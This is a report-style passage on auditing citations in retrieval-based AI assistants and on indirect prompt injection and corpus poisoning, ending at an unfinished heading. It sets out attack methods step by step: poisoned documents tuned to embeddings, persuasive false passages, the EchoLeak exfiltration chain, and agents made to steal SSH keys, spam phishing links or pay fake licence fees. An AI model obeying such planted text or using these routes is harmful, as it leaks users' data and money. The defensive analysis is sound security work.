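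Web addresses are even less reliable. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links cited by ten models and research agents from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 per cent of the links didn't open, and 3 to 13 per cent also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Rao and colleagues count the links with no copy as invented, although this would include any real page that the archive never visited.

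The rate seems to be lower in everyday use. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and classed 1 to 2 per cent of the cited addresses as invented. In Rao and colleagues' tests, three models reduced their dead links to under 1 per cent when given a tool to check them. But a working link shows only that some page exists at that address today.

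### What a citation can establish

An auditor can ask whether the model received a source, whether the source supports the answer, and whether it caused the answer. A citation alone doesn't answer any of these questions, because the model generates citations in the same way as the rest of its output.

The saved prompt shows what the model received, and citations are a poor substitute. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT cited 13 per cent of the pages its searches returned, and Grok cited 2 per cent. On some platforms, up to 5 per cent of the cited addresses weren't among the search results.

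Checking support means comparing the answer with the text, as the faithfulness scores described earlier do. In the same conversations and in a set of controlled reruns, the citation directly after a claim supported it 30 to 46 per cent of the time. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53 per cent of claims had support only in search results that the answer didn't cite. At least 15 to 20 per cent had no support in any page the researchers checked. The researchers presumably fetched many of these pages some time after the conversations, so later edits may explain some of the mismatches.

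Exact quotations are easier to check than addresses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models sections of four medical guidelines and 222 questions, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program checked that each quotation was in the source, and a model judged whether it fully supported the claim. In a further step, the researchers searched the sections each model had read for better quotations. These are percentages of each model's claims:

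| Model | With a genuine quotation | Fully supported by it | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted accurately, but its quotations usually covered only part of the claim. The last column suggests that most of its claims were sound and that it quoted too little. A shop could easily run the first check, because comparing a quotation with a saved chunk doesn't require a model.

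Judging whether a source supports a claim is harder to automate. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models as judges on a deliberately difficult set of citations. The best scored 0.75 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and the differences between the judges were within the margin of error.

### Whether the text caused the answer

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can answer from memory and then add a correct citation that had no influence on the answer. For example, a model might give a refund period of thirty days without using any document, because that period is common. Correcting the old page would then not correct the answer.

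The obvious check is a removal test, in which the software generates the answer again without a given passage. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, score each passage's influence φ as

φ = 0.8 · Δa + 0.2 · Δc

where Δa measures how much the words of the answer change and Δc how much its list of citations changes, each from 0 to 1. An answer based on ten passages takes 11 runs, so they left the test out of their main evaluation of 7,405 questions. In one worked example, a cited passage had little influence while seven uncited passages changed the output. This is less striking than it sounds, because the method sets the threshold for "influential" at about the median score for each answer. Roughly half the passages will therefore usually qualify.

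A removal test can also miss a real cause. If both the archived terms and an old blog post in the prompt give 30 days, removing only one won't change the answer, because the other still supplies the rule. Neither then appears to have caused the answer. *Jevidence* (2026) separates out such cases, along with those in which the model didn't need the document at all.

Changing the disputed fact gives a clearer test of whether a model used the retrieved passages than removing it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, usually a year, with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. They counted an answer as coming from the passages if it gave the false value and from the model's memory if it repeated the original. They put 800 questions to each of six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the answers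 they could classify came from memory.

These percentages depend on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 4.6 per cent when the false year was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3 per cent when it was 120 to 200 years off, presumably because an absurd date is easier to reject. The researchers also found that an earlier version of their test roughly doubled the rates because it left the true value in some passages' titles.

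In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages. A standard program for checking support couldn't distinguish the two kinds. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is inherent, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. Their argument is convincing for ordinary documents, but in their test the edited passages no longer contained the value in the answer. The program still missed the mismatch, so it must also be poor at detecting changed dates.

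Removal tests did only a little better, scoring 0.54 to 0.67 at identifying answers the model gave from memory, where guessing scores 0.5. Comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the passages scored 0.79 on average, which is still too inaccurate to flag individual answers. The comparison also mainly detects whether the model already knew the fact, which doesn't prove that the model used it to answer.

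Small changes in wording can also redirect a citation. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) copied four words from a model's answer into a passage the model hadn't cited, then reran the question. In one case, the model then cited a plot summary of a Batman cartoon instead of the article on Heath Ledger as its source for who played the Joker in a film. The citation moved in 9 to 15 per cent of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia and in 3 per cent on one based on other web pages. Three search agents trained to give correct answers did no better than the 7-billion-parameter model they were built from. These results show that citations depend partly on matching words, but not that the original citations were wrong.

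*CITECHOICE* (2026) examined saved search transcripts and found that the way a document was presented affected how GPT-5.4 cited it. The clearest effect was on the number of citations, a secondary measure.

To check the disputed refund answer, the shop could change 30 to 45 throughout the saved prompt and run it several times. If the answer becomes "45 days", the prompt's text determines the answer. This test works only while the provider still offers the same version of the model.

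### What commercial platforms record

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the documentation of Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Vertex AI as of May 2026. All four offer retrieval with some record of sources. Bedrock, for example, returns each document's source address with the retrieved text. But the models generate the citations, and the records are not tamper-evident, so an auditor can't detect whether someone changed them later. None of the four provides cryptographic proof of where the retrieved documents came from.

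Ansari also assessed these records against 12 combinations of an adversary's role and capability. The records were adequate against none, partly adequate against four and inadequate against two. The other six didn't apply. Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's intermediate reasoning so that their systems can detect changes when a developer sends those parts back, but no platform issues a certificate linking the final answer to the exact input and model.

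The shop also needs its own logs because it can't count on the provider to keep a copy. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets eligible customers choose no retention. Google's standard period is 90 days. A complaint in August about an answer from 3 June would come too late for the 30-day log, and these logs exist to detect misuse rather than to resolve customers' disputes.

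### Replaying a decision

In a system that searches repeatedly or revises its answers, the final prompt is only part of the story. Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *RagHarnessDebugger*, built an audit layer for a system that answers questions about non-disclosure agreements. The system drafts an answer, has models check it, sometimes fetches more passages, and then chooses among the candidate answers. It keeps four kinds of record:

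- each request to a model, identified by a hash of its exact content and stored with the response
- each candidate answer, with the evidence, citations and checks that belong to it
- the choice among the candidates, saved before the system acts on it
- a chain of events from the first search to the final answer

Hashes link the events in the chain. In the usual construction, the hash of event i is

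hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ)

where H is the hash function, eᵢ the text of the event, and + joins the two texts. Changing one event changes its hash and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute all the hashes, so the operator should regularly store the latest one somewhere that person can't alter.

After checking the hashes, the auditor can replay the run with a different decision rule, using the stored responses instead of calling a model. One rule restored the original answer whenever a checking model objected to its replacement. Dechtiar and colleagues replayed 800 runs without this rule and found that it had prevented 40 of 46 changes from a right answer to a wrong one but had also blocked 25 of 40 corrections.

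Overall accuracy alone had not shown how often the system corrected wrong drafts or spoiled right ones. The first version corrected 21 per cent of the wrong drafts and spoiled 5 per cent of the right ones, which left overall accuracy at about 80 per cent. A revised version spoiled only 0.9 per cent of the right drafts, and accuracy rose to 81.4 per cent.

A log can be replayed only up to the point where a different decision would have needed a response that nobody recorded. With enough saved scores and dates, the shop could work out whether a date filter would have put a different page into the June prompt. To estimate how the model would have answered that changed prompt, the shop would have to run the model again, and the result would be evidence of what the model probably would have done.

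### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as published in 2024, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations using the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 12's general rule doesn't list prompts or retrieved passages among the things to record.

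These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment adopted in 2026 postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The stand-alone group includes systems used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. By October, the European standards bodies had published only one of the supporting standards, on quality management, so developers have no finished standard for the logs.

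Unlike an assistant that answers questions about refunds, one that retrieves job applications and ranks the candidates is probably high-risk. Its operator will need to be able to explain a ranking months later.

### Keeping prompts and deleting personal data

Full prompts often contain personal data. A customer may mention an illness in her question, and the retriever may add her order history. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a model's training does not. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and in many cases requires them to delete it on request. It makes exceptions for data that another law requires or that someone needs for a legal claim. The shop can therefore usually keep the record of a disputed answer, but the exceptions don't justify keeping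 every conversation indefinitely in case of a dispute.

One remedy is to store the parts separately. Policy chunks, template versions and snapshot dates contain no customer data and can be kept for years. The question, order details and answer can be deleted once complaints become unlikely, which for the shop has to be well after the 60-day return period. If the shop keeps its own records, it can also choose the provider's no-retention option, so there is one fewer copy to protect.

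Removing names and order numbers before saving a prompt protects customers' privacy. But the saved prompt then differs from the one the model received, so rerunning it may give a different answer. Automatic removal can also miss identifying details, such as an unusual illness.

Removing an event from a chain of hashes breaks the chain. To allow deletion, the system can encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and compute the hashes from the encrypted version. Destroying the key then makes the text unreadable, including in backups, while the chain still passes its check. If the hashes were computed from the unencrypted text, someone who had the rest of a prompt could try all 100,000 five-digit order numbers within seconds and see which one produced the stored hash.

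Old snapshots need the same care. If a customer asks the shop to delete a product review that names her, the review may remain in every snapshot taken before her request. Removing the review changes those snapshots, so the shop has to record what kind of item it removed and when, without repeating the content.

After the shop deletes the personal part of the record, an auditor can still establish which refund rule the model received on 3 June and how old that rule was. But the auditor can no longer check whether the customer wrote that she ordered the jacket in May, which would have made "30 days" the right answer.

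## How does untrusted text enter the prompt, and what can it do there?

The product reviews in the shop's index are an untrusted source, meaning one that someone outside the operator's control can write to. Many assistants draw on several such sources.

### The ways in

| Source | Who can write to it | What someone might plant |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone who publishes a page or comments on one | Hidden text that tells an AI agent to buy something |
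| Emails | Anyone who knows or guesses the address | An invoice that tells the assistant to announce new payment details |
| Tickets and reviews | Any customer, or anyone posing as one | A review that gives a false refund period |
| Shared files | Staff, suppliers, job applicants, anyone with an editing link | A CV that tells a screening tool to give full marks |
| Agent memory | The agent itself, using whatever it has read | A note that repeats a false claim from a review |

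The invoice and the CV are real examples from the email security company Barracuda, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. The invoice contained hidden instructions for the AI that summarised the inbox to add an urgent task to change a supplier's bank details. An employee who trusted the summary would then have wired money to the attacker.

Hiding text from people is easy, because a person sees a page as the browser draws it, while an AI system often receives the underlying text. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists the usual methods, such as zero-size letters, white text on a white background, and text placed far off the screen. One scam page contained 24 attempts to instruct an AI system. But the most common method in the report's data, at 37.8 per cent, was plain visible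 text, often in places few people read, such as a page's footer.

*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (Gibney) describes a laboratory test in which hidden text in an email took over an unprotected summariser every time. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) warns that an attack may work without any input from the user. This could happen if an assistant processes new mail automatically.

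Agent memory differs from the other sources because outsiders can usually write to it only indirectly. Suppose the shop's assistant reads a review with a false refund period and saves the note "Refund period: 180 days." The note doesn't show that the claim came from a stranger, and it remains even if the shop later deletes the review. An operator who wants to trace such a claim has to store the source with every note.

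### False evidence and planted instructions

A planted review can do two kinds of harm. First, it might falsely state that the shop now accepts returns for 180 days. If the retriever selects the review, the assistant may repeat the claim, and a customer who relies on it will send her jacket back too late. Planting documents to make a system give an answer the attacker chose is called corpus poisoning. A genuine but outdated page can affect the customer in much the same way, but an attacker can choose the most damaging error.

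The review could instead tell the assistant to send everyone who asks about refunds to a form on another website, where the attacker collects card numbers. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, in which a database executes a stranger's input as a command. Greshake and colleagues added "indirect" in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), for attacks in which the user is not the attacker. They showed, for example, that hidden text on a web page could make Microsoft's Bing Chat try to extract personal information from the person using it.

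The difference matters because a model could ignore every planted instruction and still rely on false evidence. Separating instructions from data, as Zverev and colleagues tried to do, would help the assistant ignore a command in a review, but not the claim about 180 days. That attack only requires the assistant to use retrieved text as evidence, which it is supposed to do. The system can resist the claim only if it doesn't treat a review as an authority on the refund period.

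Planted instructions can do more damage than planted false facts, because they can affect everything the system can do. A false refund period changes answers about refunds, whereas an instruction might make an assistant look up another customer's order, send an email or approve a payment, if its tools allow that. Attackers often combine the two, for example by falsely claiming that the instruction comes from a trusted source.

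### Getting into the prompt

Planted text has to reach the prompt and then influence the model, so the probability of success is

P(success) = P(text reaches the prompt) × P(model is steered, given that it does)

Many early experiments did not test whether malicious text would reach the prompt when users asked ordinary questions. Some put the text in the user's latest email and then had the user ask about the latest email. Others needed the user to include special trigger words in the question. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a study by Chang, Bao and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, tested whether the text would reach the prompt without such arrangements.

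One experiment used 11 standard search test collections, each with between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, the researchers planted a single text containing an instruction to answer "Yes" to whatever the user had asked. This text never reached the top five results because it was unrelated to the questions, so its embedding was far from theirs.

The researchers then added a few words to the front of the text, chosen to move its embedding towards that of one target question. The attacker could plant only one document and couldn't see the corpus, the retriever's internal workings or the language model. The attacker needed only access to the same embedding model, which is easy to get if a vendor sells it. With 5 to 10 added tokens, the text reached the top five results almost every time in seven of the collections. In two harder collections, the rate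 typically exceeded 80 per cent with about 15 tokens. Preparing the text for one question cost as little as $0.21.

Larger and newer embedding models offered no protection. Chang and colleagues tried eight models on one set of finance questions. The prepared text reached the top five for every question with seven of them, and for 90 per cent of questions with the eighth, which was from OpenAI. But text prepared for one model often failed with another. Text prepared with the other seven models reached the OpenAI model's top five only 0 to 30 per cent of the time. An attacker therefore needs to know or guess which embedding model the shop uses, although there are only a few popular ones to try.

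The size of the corpus made no visible difference. The attack tended to succeed when the genuine documents matched the question less closely, which the researchers measured by the similarity of the fifth-best genuine document. In the collection of web passages, this averaged 0.82 for questions where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. The shop's standard refund question is probably fairly hard to attack, because several help pages match it closely. A question that no help page covers is easier to attack, so gaps in the help centre are also a security problem.

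All these tests used embeddings alone. Many larger systems also match keywords or re-rank the results with a second model, which Chang and colleagues didn't test. The added words might work less well in those systems, but relying on that would be risky until someone tests it.

The finding that unprepared text never reaches the prompt is narrower than it first seems, because retrieval is a much weaker obstacle to false evidence than to stray commands. An order to say "Yes" is off the subject of almost any question, but a false claim about refunds is on the subject of questions about refunds. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) had a language model write short passages that gave a false answer to a particular question, without trying to improve their ranking. These passages reached the top ten for about 61.5 per cent of the questions. Korn used the top ten rather than the top five and a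 different embedding model, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the subject of the text seems to be the main reason for the gap.

### Steering the model

The first systematic study of corpus poisoning was PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues. According to Korn, one part of each planted text resembled the target question, so that the system would retrieve it, and another part stated the false answer as fact. When the researchers planted five such texts per question in systems that retrieved five passages, the systems gave the false answer more than 90 per cent of the time.

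Korn objects that in this set-up the attacker's texts can fill the whole prompt. If the model receives only five passages and they all agree, it has no conflict to resolve, and it would be odd for its answer to contradict them. A later attack, CorruptRAG, plants only one text, which has to compete with genuine passages by discrediting them. In the shop example, the planted text would say that many pages give 60 days, call them outdated, and give a false period as the latest one.

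An honest correction can read the same way. When the shop changed its rule, a careful employee might have written that some older pages still list 30 days and that the right period is now 60. Models must accept such corrections for retrieval to keep them current, but the wording alone doesn't distinguish an honest correction from a false one. Shepard's small model showed the same weakness with false updates that named the question.

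Korn tested this attack on four kinds of system, all running on GPT-5-mini, with 921 questions and 2.68 million passages from Wikipedia. The questions were ones for which the top ten included a passage with the right answer. The systems worked as follows:

- The standard system puts ten passages into one prompt and answers once.
- The agent can search repeatedly before it answers.
- In the debate system, ten copies of the model each read one passage, argue over several rounds, and leave a further copy to write the answer.
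- The recursive system gets every passage from the relevant articles, typically about 2,600, and writes small programs to search and compare them.

The table shows how often each system gave the attacker's answer. It covers only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack and for which it received the planted passage.

| System | Plain false passage | Passage that also discredits other sources |
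|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Agent | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Recursive | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The standard system, the agent and the recursive system all answered about 92 per cent of the questions correctly when there was no attack. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown that one planted passage fooled the standard system more than three times as often as the recursive one.

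Across all 921 questions, the plain passage reached the standard system's prompt 61.5 per cent of the time and, when it did, succeeded 52.1 per cent of the time. Multiplying these, as in the formula, gives 32 per cent, close to the 32.8 per cent that Korn measured. The small difference arises because the system sometimes gives the same wrong answer without the passage. CorruptRAG's passage reached the prompt almost every time and succeeded in 83 per cent of cases. If the plain passage had always reached the prompt, it would presumably have succeeded about 52 per cent of the time. So about 19 points of the 50-point difference between the two passages come from better retrieval and 31 from more persuasive wording. For the agent, wording accounts for about 29 of the 34 points. Preventing attackers from manipulating the ranking would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

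Korn's experiment can't show why the recursive system did best. That system may reason better about conflicts, or the planted passage may have had less influence among 2,600 genuine ones than among ten. The debate system's result is also hard to interpret, because the system answered only 57 per cent of the questions correctly even without an attack, and Korn's version differs from the original. The attacker didn't know which kind of system would read the passage, and one who did might write a passage that works better against an agent.

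The systems rarely alerted the user to a problem. Under the stronger attack, a model acting as judge rated 7.5 per cent of the standard system's answers and 21.6 per cent of the debate system's as correct and also mentioning the contradiction. Manual checks showed that only about half of these ratings were right, so the true shares are probably nearer 4 and 10 per cent.

### From one email to stolen keys

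An attacker who steers a system that can act can cause more than a wrong answer. Chang and colleagues built agents that could search a mailbox, send emails, read the contact list and run programs. They filled the mailbox with real emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and wrote ten questions that the mailbox's owner might ask. For each question they planted one email and ran the test five times. The table gives average success rates for emails that contained both the likely question and the specially chosen words.

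| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Dictate the answer | 16% | 4% |
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Make the agent copy the planted instructions into its own emails | 18% | 64% |
| Run a program that steals login keys, single agent | 2% | 22% |
| Run a program that steals login keys, team of agents | 80% | 36% |

The keys are SSH keys, files that let their holder log in to other computers. The paper's abstract reports a success rate of over 80 per cent for stealing them with GPT-4o, but the detailed results show an average of 80 per cent, and only for a team of agents. A single GPT-4o agent almost always failed to run the program.

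Chang and colleagues suggest that the division of labour caused the difference. In the team, one agent reads the mail and another runs programs. The second agent receives the attacker's code from the first and never sees the email it came from, so it has fewer signs that the code is malicious. GPT-4o is an old model, and these rates are weak evidence about current ones. If the explanation is right, though, a team of newer models could have the same weakness, because it comes from what each agent sees.

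The third goal in the table would let an attack spread. If an agent copies the planted instructions into the emails it sends, they land in the recipients' mailboxes, where other agents can retrieve them. The attack can then reach organisations whose addresses the attacker never knew.

These experiments also show that an attacker may not need any special preparation. For every goal except self-copying, an email that copied the likely question reached the top five every time. With the team of GPT-4o agents, copying the question was enough to steal the keys in 56 per cent of trials. One person's mailbox may contain less competing text than a collection of millions of web passages, and employees' routine questions are easy to guess.

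### Why the damage depends on permissions

The harm that planted text can do depends on what actions the system can take. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes a browser assistant that can only summarise pages as low risk, and an agent that can send emails, run commands or make payments as a high-impact target.

For data theft, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three ingredients that are dangerous in combination:

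- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate with the outside world

An agent that reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send information out can follow an attacker's instructions to look up something private and send it to the attacker. Willison gives the example of a tool that connected AI systems to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Anyone could file a problem report on a public project, and the tool could access the user's private projects and publish proposed changes. An attacker could therefore file a report with instructions that made the agent copy private material into a public project.

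Outward communication is easy to overlook because it includes much more than sending emails. If an assistant's answer can contain an image from another website, the user's browser fetches that image as soon as the answer appears. An attacker who hosts the image and gets the assistant to add a customer's address to the end of its URL will receive that address with the request. A link has the same effect if the user clicks it.

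The three ingredients often come from different tools. Willison points out that the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models, encourages users to combine tools from different makers. Each tool may be reasonable by itself, but someone who connects an email tool, a file tool and a web browser has assembled all three ingredients, perhaps without noticing, and no single vendor could have prevented it.

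In the shop, an assistant that reads reviews and order histories and can show images has all three. If it can't look up orders, an attacker can't use a planted review to steal other customers' private data from them. If it never reads reviews or other text from outsiders, an attacker can't use that text to give it instructions. If it can't send anything out, an attacker can't use it to transmit stolen data.

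Removing one ingredient prevents data theft but not every kind of harm. A planted review can still make the assistant give a false refund period, which requires only untrusted content. If the assistant can approve refunds, an instruction to approve one can cost the shop money without any private data leaving the system. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the attack that succeeded most often sent a phishing link to every contact and mainly harmed the recipients.

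### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails, chats and files. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published an attack on Copilot, which it named EchoLeak. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the attacker's email.

1. The attacker sends an employee an email. Its instructions read as if they were meant for the employee and never mention an AI system, so Microsoft's filter for planted instructions lets them through.

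2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot about a work matter. If the email seems relevant, the retriever puts it into the same prompt as internal documents. The attacker can improve the odds with a long email on many subjects, because each of its chunks can match a different question.

3. The planted text tells the model to take the most sensitive information in its prompt and add it to the web address of an image.

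4. Copilot normally removes outside links and images from its answers. The attacker uses a less common way of writing them, which the filter misses.

5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It accepts images only from approved sites, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft service that is on the approved list and passes it on. The sensitive information arrives at the attacker's server as part of the address.

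All three of Willison's ingredients were present. Copilot had access to internal documents, anyone could put text into the mailbox, and the image could carry data out. Microsoft had one protection against the untrusted text and two against data leaving, but each had a gap. The company fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

Willison lists demonstrations similar to EchoLeak against products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, GitHub, Slack and others between 2023 and 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. That stops the theft, but the model is still as likely to follow planted instructions as before.

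### What attackers planted in 2026

Researchers found all of these flaws, so the flaws show what attackers could do but not what criminals have done. In 2026, several security teams looked for planted text on live websites.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. A program first looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Google's Gemini model then classified each passage by its purpose, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection that quoted these phrases.

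Many of the real cases were pranks, such as hidden requests to change the assistant's tone. Others promoted a business, tried to keep AI systems away from a site, or gave them harmless guidance on how to summarise it. A small number tried to steal data, and several contained instructions to delete the files on the reader's computer. Google found little sophistication and no widespread use of the methods that researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious cases grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media.

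Unit 42 found a similar mixture of aims in its own data. The most common was to produce irrelevant output (28.6 per cent), followed by destroying data (14.2 per cent). Its most elaborate case was the scam page with 24 attempts, which advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented comments. The page contained hidden instructions for any AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 called this the first reported case of its kind, but knew of no confirmed instance of such an attack succeeding against a working ad-review system.

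The security company Forcepoint published Sewani's ten examples in April. They range from a request for a poem about corn to detailed instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani considers the payment instructions a weapon ready for use, while Google describes most of what it found as experiments and pranks. The examples are consistent with both views. One contains a request for a secret key, but also an instruction not to reveal "the flag", which is what hacking contests call the solution to a puzzle, so it may have been written to stop contestants from cheating.

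Adding up the cases from these reports would overstate the problem, because some appear in more than one report. The page with the $5,000 payment is in both Sewani's list and Unit 42's. A site that tries to make agents buy running shoes appears in Unit 42's report and in a list of related sites in Zscaler's July report, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

Zscaler, another security company, examined two campaigns that look more like organised fraud. In one, the attackers created a fake documentation page for a programming tool and pushed it up the search results. They hid text on the page telling AI agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The same person or group had ten projects on GitHub that linked to similar sites. In the other campaign, the attackers imitated the site of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed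 models to rank the fake site first.

To test this, Zscaler built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool that used no real money and had no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models. Four of them paid for the licence: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In the DeBank test, no model was fooled when it also saw the genuine site. When the genuine site was absent, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake alongside other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page shown. Good genuine documents make it harder for a planted one to reach the prompt, as Chang and colleagues found, and they also make it less convincing once it is there.

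Zscaler's test shows that the fake licence page could have made some agents pay, but it is much less certain that any did. Although the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, SC Media reports that none matched the small fee listed on the page. Even a matching payment could have come from a person, since human visitors saw the same offer. However, the page also accepted cards, and outsiders can't see those payments.

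Zscaler's report documents payments only in its own sandbox. But the AI-generated summary in the OECD incident database's entry on the report, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses.

Attacks in email are harder to count than attacks in web pages, because mailboxes are private. In October, Barracuda analysed a phishing campaign with separate lures for the employee and the employee's AI assistant. The employee got a password-protected attachment, which security software has trouble inspecting. Hidden text aimed at the assistant could make it describe the message as legitimate or urgent. Mascellino notes that Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

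None of the reports from Google, Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler traces a real loss to planted text, but their methods were very unlikely to find one. A scan of web pages shows what someone wrote, but not which agents read it or what they did next. The victim may not know either. If a planted review made the shop's assistant give a customer the wrong refund period, the error would look like any other mistake by the assistant, unless the shop had saved the prompt and someone noticed that the rule came from a review.

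## Which defences reduce the risk, and at what price?

A planted review with a false refund period passes through several stages before a customer acts on it, and the shop can intervene at each one. Early defences keep the review out of the prompt, and later ones limit its influence on the answer or on the assistant's actions. Most also have drawbacks when nobody is attacking.

### Before retrieval

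The simplest defence is to control who can write to the documents used for each kind of answer. The shop could keep its own pages in one index and customers' reviews in another, and have the software search only the shop's pages when a customer asks about refunds. A review then can't reach the prompt for that question, however closely an attacker has matched the question's wording. This blocks both false claims and planted instructions, which few of the later defences do.

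Keeping reviews and official text in separate indexes makes the system less useful. A customer who asks whether a jacket runs small needs the reviews, and the software that sorts the questions will sometimes pick the wrong index. The separation also fails if an attacker takes over an employee's account, or if a supplier's product text is added to the official index without anyone reading it. An operator therefore has to know every way text can enter the corpus.

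For live web search, the equivalent is a list of approved sites. The list excludes a site that an attacker set up last week, but not a comment that the attacker posted on an approved site. It also excludes every useful site that nobody has added.

The software can also check documents as they arrive. Indexing only the text that a browser would display removes most hidden instructions, but the most common method in Unit 42's data was plain visible text, which passes this check. A classifier can look for passages that read like instructions, but OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) warns that such filters usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. In OpenAI's example, what looks like an ordinary office email about a company restructuring asks the reader to look up an employee's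 name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In tests, it worked on ChatGPT half the time.

A person would catch some of these, but checking by hand adds delay. That delay is acceptable for a returns page that changes twice a year, but not for thousands of reviews.

### Choosing what reaches the prompt

Documents can next be filtered after the search has ranked them and before any enter the prompt. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a filter for this stage in *SearchInject*. It scores each of the top 100 results by combining the page's relevance, signs that someone has manipulated its ranking (such as a title stuffed with search terms), and the likelihood that its text contains instructions. The filter skips pages that score too high and fills the ten places in the prompt from the rest.

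The test used 300 questions about scientific abstracts, with four kinds of planted page for each. With keyword search, the planted page reached the top ten in 94 per cent of cases without the filter and 16 per cent with it. The filter gave similar reductions with two other search methods. When there was no attack, it hardly changed the ranking of genuine pages, but it wrongly removed about 0.6 per cent of them. If each of ten pages independently had that chance of being removed, about 6 per cent of prompts would lose a genuine page, although the next result would replace it.

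These figures measure exposure, and nobody has yet shown that the filter reduces successful attacks. In a follow-up with two small models, Zhou and colleagues couldn't confirm that either model ever obeyed the planted instruction, even without the filter, so they had no confirmed attacks against which to measure a reduction. The attackers also didn't adapt their pages to the filter. Instructions phrased as questions were the hardest to catch, and one group of them still reached the prompt half the time.

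*MINE*, by Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), doesn't look for attacks at all. It splits the retrieved text into short spans of a sentence or two and keeps the group of spans that best fits the question. For a group G and a question q, it maximises

score(G) = −½ ln(1 − cos²(q, G)) − 0.4 · V(G)

Here cos(q, G) is the similarity between the question and the group's average embedding, and V is how widely the group's embeddings are scattered around that average. The first term rises steeply with similarity, from 0.05 at a similarity of 0.3 to 0.51 at 0.8. An instruction to advertise running shoes, planted in a page about architecture, is far from both the question and the other spans, so it lowers the score through both terms.

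Phan and colleagues tested MINE against five styles of planted instruction. Llama-3.1-70B followed the instruction 70 per cent of the time without a defence and less than 1 per cent of the time with MINE. With no attack, MINE lowered accuracy only from 92.5 to 92.2 per cent. The method needs no extra call to a language model, and on long texts it ran faster than the two defences they timed it against, because the model had less text to process. It did worse against an attacker who knew the method and wrote instructions on the same subject as the document. These instructions succeeded 5 per cent of the time in short texts and 23 per cent of the time in texts of about 4,000 words.

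A false claim about refunds easily passes MINE when the question is about refunds, because the claim is relevant to the question. The method also assumes the text is ordinary prose and may split tables or code badly.

### Marking retrieved text as data

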